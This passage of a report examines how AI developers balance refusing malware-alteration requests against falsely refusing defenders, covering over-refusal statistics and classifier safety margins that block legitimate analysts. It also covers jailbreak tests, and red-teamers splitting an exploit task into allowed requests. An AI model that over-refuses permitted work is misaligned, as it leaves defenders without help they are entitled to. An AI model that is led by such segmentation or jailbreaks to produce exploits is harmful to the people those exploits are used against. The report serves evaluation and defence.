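This is good evidence that the method works in general, but only indirect evidence about malware. Cybersecurity prompts were part of a broad category of illicit behaviour, and the paper gives no separate result for them. Offering a useful alternative also earned three points out of four on the scale. Harmless test data deserves that score if the tester wants to check a rule's logic, but not if they need to know how a product handles unfamiliar malware. Reviewers chosen for their record on general office tasks may not notice which of these the tester needs.

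### Pairs of similar requests

A developer can teach the boundary more directly with pairs of requests that sound alike but should get different answers. Linder and colleagues built pairs that differed on only one of their five dimensions. One request, for a script that finds common mistakes in cloud security settings, was refused in one pair and allowed in another because the pairs illustrated different policies. A developer therefore has to settle its policy before labeling such pairs.

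The pairs below are illustrative and don't come from any developer's training data. They assume a policy of giving unverified users explanations and harmless test data but no new malware.

| Answer in full | Decline and offer an alternative | What the requester would receive |
|---|---|---|
| "Change our rule until it catches this variant." | "Change this variant until our rule misses it." | A better rule, or malware that evades the rule |
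| "Write the log entries a new variant of this stealer might leave, so we can test our rule." | "Write a new variant of this stealer, so we can test our rule." | Text records, or a working program |
| "Compare these two variants and list what changed." | "Use these two variants to make a third." | An analysis, or new malware |
| "Explain why our EDR missed this sample." | "Make a sample that our EDR will miss." | A reason for the gap, or a program that exploits it |

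Words such as "variant", "rule" and "EDR" appear in both columns, so the model can't tell the requests apart by reacting to those words. The training answers in the second column should still do something useful, such as reviewing the rule, so that the model learns where the line is and also how to help people whose requests cross it.

Other pairs should have the same label despite a difference in wording. For example, adding "I am authorised to do this" should not change whether the model accepts a request. The older models that Campbell and colleagues studied wrongly declined requests they would have accepted without that claim.

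The training set also needs whole conversations, because a model trained only on single messages can't learn how earlier turns change what a request means. For example, "That didn't work, try another version" is harmless if the assistant has just drafted a detection rule, but it is a request for another attempt at evasion if the assistant has just altered a sample.

### Training agents and adjusting for risky accounts

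OpenAI has since extended its safety training to cover actions as well as answers. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes simulated tasks, built from real cybersecurity-related use, in which the model learns to avoid harmful steps while working as an agent. These tasks are closer than a single question and answer to how a malware developer would use a current model.

OpenAI also trained Astra to resist attempts to talk it out of refusing. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of adversarial cybersecurity prompts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison somewhat favours Astra, because OpenAI used prompts designed to defeat earlier models. But half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, so Astra had not simply learned to recognise familiar attacks.

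A high refusal rate can also come from a tendency to refuse legitimate requests along with harmful ones. The smaller GPT-6 Luna scored 87.5% on the same test, and OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher robustness scores may reflect this tendency.

OpenAI also trained Astra with a stricter setting for accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk. Under this setting, Astra refuses most of the dual-use cybersecurity work it would normally allow. If OpenAI wrongly flags a malware analyst's account, the analyst may lose help with ordinary work as well.

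### Why classifiers block harmless requests on purpose

Classifiers sometimes miss harmful requests, and some users try to trick them, so Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic accepted more false refusals so that it could release Fable 5's other abilities widely.

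Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That average covers all users, most of whom presumably never mention malware, so it is weak evidence of how often a security analyst would be blocked.

The margin also limits the damage when someone gets past a classifier. A trick that works only slightly will probably unlock a request from the margin, not one of the dangerous requests beyond it. Anthropic describes a case from June 2026 as an example. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws, and the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model for over two weeks. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same flaws. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, though it also flags more harmless coding and debugging.

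Moving a classifier's boundary reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Suppose that users send 10,000 requests about malware, of which 100 ask for an altered sample and 9,900 ask for analysis. With invented figures, the choice might look like this:

| Safety margin | Alteration requests missed | Analysis requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 20 | 99 |
| Medium | 5 | 495 |
| Wide | 1 | 1,980 |

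Going from the medium to the wide margin blocks four more alteration requests and 1,485 more analysis requests. Some or all of those four may come from defenders. A developer concerned only with malware variants would probably choose the medium margin. But Anthropic's classifiers also have to stop people from building chains of exploits, which could do far more damage, so a wide margin is easier to justify.

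This trade-off especially affects malware analysts. In most of cybersecurity, Anthropic's two dual-use categories lie between clearly harmful and clearly benign work, and Anthropic says the margin overlaps considerably with the lower-risk category. Malware work has little middle ground, because taking a sample apart is benign and modifying it is prohibited. A margin around modification therefore directly restricts legitimate analysis.

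A developer can reduce both errors only by making the classifier better at telling requests apart. This may have happened with Fable 5.2. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that blocked requests fell by 55% in early testing, although Anthropic considers the safeguards no weaker than before.

OpenAI uses two classifiers in sequence. A fast one checks whether a conversation concerns a sensitive subject such as cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model classifies any risk the answer poses and determines whether to block it. This arrangement suits malware requests because the fast classifier can flag both analysis and alteration, and the reasoning model can then check what the answer would provide.

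### Training more permissive models

A provider can make a model more permissive for vetted users by removing the external filters or by changing the model's training. Anthropic took the first approach with Mythos 5, lifting some of Fable 5's safeguards. OpenAI removes external filters for Daybreak Blue and changes the training for Daybreak Red. Daybreak Red uses GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol trained further to improve its cybersecurity skills and to refuse fewer high-risk, dual-use tasks.

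In August 2026, OpenAI published the share of advanced offensive requests that each of these models completed:

| Model | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol under Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with standard safeguards | 1.5% |

Removing the filters from Sol raised its completion rate by only half a percentage point, so nearly all the refusals on this test came from the model's own training. The filters may still be useful, because they could stop an answer if somebody tricked the model into giving it.

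The filters mattered much more for less extreme work. According to OpenAI, Daybreak Blue raised Sol's completion rate from 5% to 90% for programs that prove a flaw is exploitable, and from 8% to 66% for red-teaming tasks. Astra's rates rose similarly, from 2.4% to 92% and from 7.4% to 76.9%, but even under Daybreak Blue it fully completed only 3.5% of the advanced requests. OpenAI has in effect trained its general models to refuse the most dangerous work, while much of the work that verified defenders need is blocked by filters that OpenAI can switch off.

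This division is sensible, but the figures don't show which side malware mutation falls on. The advanced test covers tasks such as chaining exploits, bypassing logins and gaining higher privileges on a computer. It doesn't measure detection work, so Sol's score of 2.0% doesn't mean it refuses to review detection rules or analyse malware. GPT-5.6-Cyber's 95.0% also doesn't show that it would alter a malware sample.

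If a model refuses to alter samples because of its training, removing the filters won't help a verified tester, who will need a model trained differently. Training a model to refuse less can also fall short or have side effects. OpenAI says security researchers complained that GPT-5.5-Cyber kept refusing requests. Its successor refuses much less, but did worse than Sol, the general model, on a test of finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI attributes this to the successor sometimes writing shorter, less detailed reports. A detection engineer who mainly needs analysis and clear explanations may therefore be better off using Sol without filters.

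## How can the policy be tested for both kinds of error?

A developer that has trained a model to review detection rules but not to alter malware needs to know two error rates. The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that the model helps with. The false refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests that the model refuses or a safeguard blocks.

Neither the rate of helping attackers nor the rate of refusing defenders means much alone, because a model can bring the first to zero by refusing every request and the second to zero by answering every request.

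### What two respectable rates can produce

Suppose a system receives 10,000 requests, 1% of them malicious. It blocks 95% of the malicious requests and 10% of the legitimate ones.

| | Malicious | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 95 | 990 | 1,085 |
| Answered | 5 | 8,910 | 8,915 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The system blocks more than ten defenders for every attacker because defenders outnumber attackers 99 to one, so even a small share of them is a large number. If half the requests were malicious, the same two rates would give 4,750 correct blocks and 500 false ones. Test sets often have a similar mix because testers need enough harmful examples to measure anything. Developers can estimate the two rates from such a set, but they also need to know the mix in real traffic to work out whether the system mostly blocks attackers or defenders.

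Overall accuracy is a worse guide. This system gives the right result for 9,005 requests, or 90%, while a system with no safeguards would be right 99% of the time. The share of sessions that trigger a safeguard can't replace either rate, because it mixes correct blocks with false ones. Anthropic's figure of less than 5% for Fable 5 measures this share.

### Weighting the errors by harm

Counting errors gives each one equal weight, even when some do much more harm than others. Under the invented values from the expected-value test, an altered sample does $20,000 of expected harm if given to an attacker and saves a defender $200. The 95 correct blocks then prevent $1.9 million of harm, while the 990 false ones cost defenders $198,000, so the system is well worth using. If the requests are only for an explanation of a weak rule, and helping an attacker does $100 of harm, the same 95 blocks prevent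 only $9,500 of harm while the false ones still cost defenders $198,000, so the system does far more harm than good.

A safeguard can be worth having even if a stricter version isn't. Suppose a tighter setting catches 99 of the 100 malicious requests and blocks 20% of the legitimate ones. It prevents $80,000 of harm by stopping four more attackers, but costs $198,000 by blocking another 990 defenders. The change is worth making only if helping one attacker does more than $49,500 of harm. A variant of a worm that destroys data could easily do more harm than that, but a variant of an old password stealer probably wouldn't.

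Averages also hide the worst cases. Linder and colleagues point out that a few attacks cause most of the damage, so a developer should list every missed request that involves highly destructive malware instead of only counting it in a percentage. For the other requests, testers can assign each one a weight before the test, based on how serious an error would be, then add up the weights of the errors. The weights will be rough guesses, but leaving them out treats every error as equally serious, which is certainly wrong.

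### When is refusing a defender an error?

If a policy withholds new malware from all unverified users, a model that declines an honest tester's request for a variant has followed the policy correctly, but the tester still goes without the variant. Campbell and colleagues counted every refusal as an error, which is a reasonable way to measure what defenders lose but doesn't show whether the model followed its policy. A developer should report defenders' losses separately from the model's mistakes in applying the policy, because retraining the model can only fix the mistakes. If the policy itself denies defenders too much, the developer has to change the policy.

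Safe completions further complicate scoring because they are neither compliance nor simple refusal. For example, a model might decline to alter a sample but repair the detection rule and write harmless test data. Testers therefore need to give what the user received separate scores for safety and usefulness.

### Building a test set

Matched pairs of requests can test a model as well as train it, because they show which details of a request affect its response. The developer has to keep the test pairs out of the training data, or a good score may only show that the model has memorized them. Three kinds of pair matter most for malware mutation. The results below assume an unverified user and a policy that withholds new malware.

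| What differs | First request | Second request | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the wording | Explain a rule's weakness, in neutral language | The same request in vocabulary that attackers also use | Help with both |
| Only the claimed role | Alter a sample, with no reason given | The same request from a self-described detection engineer | Decline both and offer alternatives |
| Only what the model delivers | Describe what a sample does | Produce a changed version of the same sample | Help with the first only |

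A pair should count as correct only if both answers are correct. A model that refuses everything then passes only one of the three kinds, the role pairs, and a model that answers everything passes only the wording pairs.

Role pairs are worth including because models err in both directions. The older models that Campbell and colleagues studied refused more often when students mentioned their authorisation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 had the opposite fault, accepting claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

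Pairs invented by testers will miss some of the ways people really write, so the set also needs real defenders' prompts. The student competition, which produced 2,390 prompts, is a good model for collecting them, but none of its prompts came from attackers, so they can measure only false refusals. Anthropic instead drew on cybersecurity traffic to two of its Opus models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. This sample is more varied but leaves out sessions that mix analysis with riskier work, where a classifier is most likely to make mistakes. Traffic also under-represents any task that users have stopped requesting because they expect a refusal.

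Long conversations need separate tests. Anthropic has policy experts write a persona, aims and tactics for an imaginary user, and another Claude model then plays that user over many turns. In conversations on subjects such as extremism and influence operations, reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. Both faults would matter if a user started with a detection rule and gradually moved to requesting one altered sample after another. The tests should also include long conversations that stay legitimate throughout, to check that a model doesn't treat an analyst as suspect just because they keep discussing malware.

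When an agent can use tools, testers have to check what it did as well as what it wrote, because it could alter a file and then decline in its final message. OpenAI builds some of its agent tests from records of real cybersecurity-related use and scores the agent's actions. Anthropic gives an automated attacker up to 400 calls to a protected model, then has software check whether the attacker achieved a specific harmful goal. A fair test would also include legitimate jobs, such as repairing a rule and running its unit tests, and check that the agent finished them.

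A test of malware mutation can produce new malware if the model fails. Testers can reduce this risk by giving the model an inert file that resembles malware, or by running the test in a sealed laboratory and destroying the output.

The set also has to be large enough to catch rare failures. If a model declines all 100 requests to alter a sample, the true harmful compliance rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. With 300 requests and no failures, the upper limit falls to about 1%.

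### Who should label the requests?

The labellers should include detection engineers, malware analysts and people with experience attacking systems, because each group will notice different uses for an answer. They should see any attached file and label each request independently. Preferably, they should not be the people who wrote the policy or trained the classifier. A language model can label more requests for less money, but it may make the same mistakes as the model under test, so experts should check a sample of its labels.

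Experts will disagree more on some questions than on others. Linder and colleagues saw only minor disagreement about how much of an attack a request would accomplish. For more subjective ratings, they suggest drawing on incident reports and statistics from security forums.

If two labellers disagree because they read an ambiguous request differently, the tester can rewrite the request. If they agree on the facts but not on the right answer, the policy probably has a gap that its writers should close. Some requests will remain contested after both fixes. A majority vote would treat a three-to-two split as settled, so it is better to report results on these requests separately and leave them out of both error rates.

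Graders also need instructions for doubtful cases. Anthropic grades its tests of harmful requests conservatively, so an answer that discourages a dangerous activity can still count as a failure if it includes procedural detail. This exposes more potential problems but produces a higher failure rate than lenient grading would.

### From CyberSecEval to current benchmarks

Early safety benchmarks mostly measured harmful compliance. According to Campbell and colleagues, tests such as HarmBench count every refusal as a good result. Meta's CyberSecEval 2 (2024) measured a false refusal rate specifically for cybersecurity, using artificial exercises in the style of hacking competitions. Among broader benchmarks, OR-Bench measures only excessive refusals, while FORTRESS measures both these and successful attempts to get past a model's safeguards. Campbell and colleagues, who replaced artificial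 exercises with prompts from real defenders, recommend that developers also measure how refusals affect defenders' work and whether models respond sensibly to context.

Developers now publish some figures for both kinds of error. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1, without its production safeguards, on harmful and benign requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. With no standing instructions, the model gave harmless responses to 94.67% of the harmful requests and refused none of the benign ones. With the instructions that Anthropic uses in its Claude.ai app, it gave harmless responses to 99.53% of the harmful requests and refused 0.34% of the benign ones. The instructions prevented about nine-tenths of the harmful answers and added roughly one refusal per 300 benign requests, which is an excellent trade if the benign requests resemble real ones.

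Such averages are a poor guide to any one field. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives an example from Vals AI's tests of Fable 5. When Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, the combined score on a set of graduate-level science questions was 93.18%. The score falls to 55.56% when the article counts refusals as failures, so the safeguards must have stopped Fable 5 from answering at least 37% of the questions. On Vals AI's overall index, the same change lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. A developer could similarly report a low false refusal rate for cybersecurity as a whole while blocking a large share of malware analysis.

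For cybersecurity, Anthropic compares both kinds of error but publishes the false refusals as charts. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked far fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's. They also reached the top score on Anthropic's set of harmful requests, which is reassuring, but the set is now too easy to show whether a later version catches more.

### How did GPT-6 Astra score?

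OpenAI's most prominent figure is that Astra refused 91.5% of adversarial cybersecurity prompts, compared with 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This measures only one of the two errors. OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals of 88.4–94.4% and 53.9–64.1%, so chance doesn't explain the difference. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* that Astra still complied with the other 8.5%.

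The 8.5% success rate came from adversarial prompts, so it is not the rate for ordinary malicious requests. OpenAI also tested the model without the classifiers that protect it in normal use. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, so OpenAI runs a separate test in which the model passes only if it resists every attempt in a series. Astra also did better than earlier models on that test.

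The jailbreak test has no matching figure for legitimate cybersecurity requests, though OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests across its general safety tests. The closest figures covering both kinds of error in a single dangerous field come from biology, including a test by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
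|---|---|---|
| Adversarial cybersecurity prompts refused | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| Average safety score in cybersecurity chats (maximum 1) | 0.983 | 0.970 |
| Average safety score in realistic cybersecurity agent tasks (maximum 1) | 0.985 | 0.997 |
| SecureBio: biology requests correctly refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| SecureBio: benign biology requests refused | 1% | 4.7% |
| OpenAI: benign biology requests refused | 1.1% | 2.2% |

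In SecureBio's biology test, Astra refused more of the requests it should refuse, but it also refused more legitimate ones. If false refusals in cybersecurity rose as they did in that test, the system in the invented example would block about 366 more defenders in every 10,000 requests. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether they rose. Before the launch, OpenAI said it expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately intended, including for defenders.

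Astra scored slightly worse than Sol on safety in chats drawn from real use, although it scored better in realistic agent tasks. A model that resists deliberate trickery therefore may not judge ordinary requests well, and most people who ask for a malware variant will do so without trying to trick the model.

### Harmful tasks in harmless pieces

A model can answer every request correctly and still help with an attack if the user splits the attack across several requests (request segmentation). Linder and colleagues' framework judges single prompts, so they call it necessary but not sufficient. They expect that judging whole sequences would catch more of these cases, though not all.

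In a test of Fable 5.1, the outside testing company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to obtain working exploits for known flaws. Anthropic reports that the safeguards blocked requests that stated the goal. In ten sessions, however, the testers split the task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows. Four of those sessions produced a working exploit, with a second, less capable model supplying the critical parts.

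A test that scored each request separately would have found no errors in those four sessions. Anthropic expects that less capable models could have produced similar results without help. If so, Fable 5.1 provided little uplift. That argument depends on what other models can do, so it may not hold for a more capable successor.

A provider that monitors accounts can see patterns that no single conversation contains. OpenAI considers harmful work that a user spreads over several sessions, accounts, products and tools. When an account raises enough concern, OpenAI may monitor it more closely, restrict what it can do, suggest that the user apply for verified access, or suspend or ban it. Businesses that serve many people can label each user's traffic, which lets OpenAI act against one person instead of the whole business.

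Account-level measures make both kinds of error too. OpenAI calls them a coarse tool and accepts that they may flag valuable defensive work. A malware analyst who studies dozens of malicious files in a week and repeatedly asks why a product missed them could look like someone trying to evade detection. Wrongly restricting the analyst's account does more harm than wrongly blocking one request, so a person should review serious penalties. Account-level measures can also miss an attacker who uses models from two companies, because neither company sees the whole task.

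Testers can evaluate account monitoring on complete simulated histories, some from attackers who split up a task and others from analysts doing ordinary work. They can then calculate both error rates per account. They can also measure how much of the task the attackers finished before the provider stepped in, because a ban after the last piece is of little use.

### How serious is a successful bypass?

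A rate can't fully describe harmful compliance because cases vary so much in seriousness. A jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, might release one harmless answer or a whole class of dangerous ones. People can also disagree widely about how serious a jailbreak is, as they did over Fable 5 in June 2026. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) describes reports that researchers had apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks, while Anthropic concluded that the technique had released only routine defensive work.

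With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Anthropic scores a finding on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score of 4 requires expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences if misused.
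- **Breadth** is how many different offensive tasks the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one software flaw scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score, and one that takes months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores 0.

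Scoring stops at CJS-0 if there is no capability gain. Otherwise the four scores add up to a provisional level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it if no fix will be available soon, if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another, or if a single output is severe enough by itself.

The capability gain from a jailbreak depends on when it happens. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have scored well above zero, on the draft's assumption that no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak result would score CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

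A jailbreak that yields one trivial change to an old malware sample would probably score CJS-0 on this scale if free tools can make the same change. A technique that reliably gets a model to rework many kinds of malware until current products no longer detect them would score high on both gain and breadth, but a simple count would record each of the two as one failure.

Anthropic also opened a public programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security problems, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It planned to have a team monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. By September, Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5 or Fable 5.1. OpenAI says it is also working with industry partners on a common rating system.

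The CJS scale has no counterpart for false refusals. A researcher who gets one dangerous answer can have it graded and perhaps fixed, but a defender who loses a day to a mistaken block has no comparable measure to cite. This could push developers towards stricter safeguards, especially because reviewers can raise a jailbreak's level but not lower it. A similar scale could grade a false refusal by how urgent the work was, how many people the same mistake affects, and how long the next best alternative takes.
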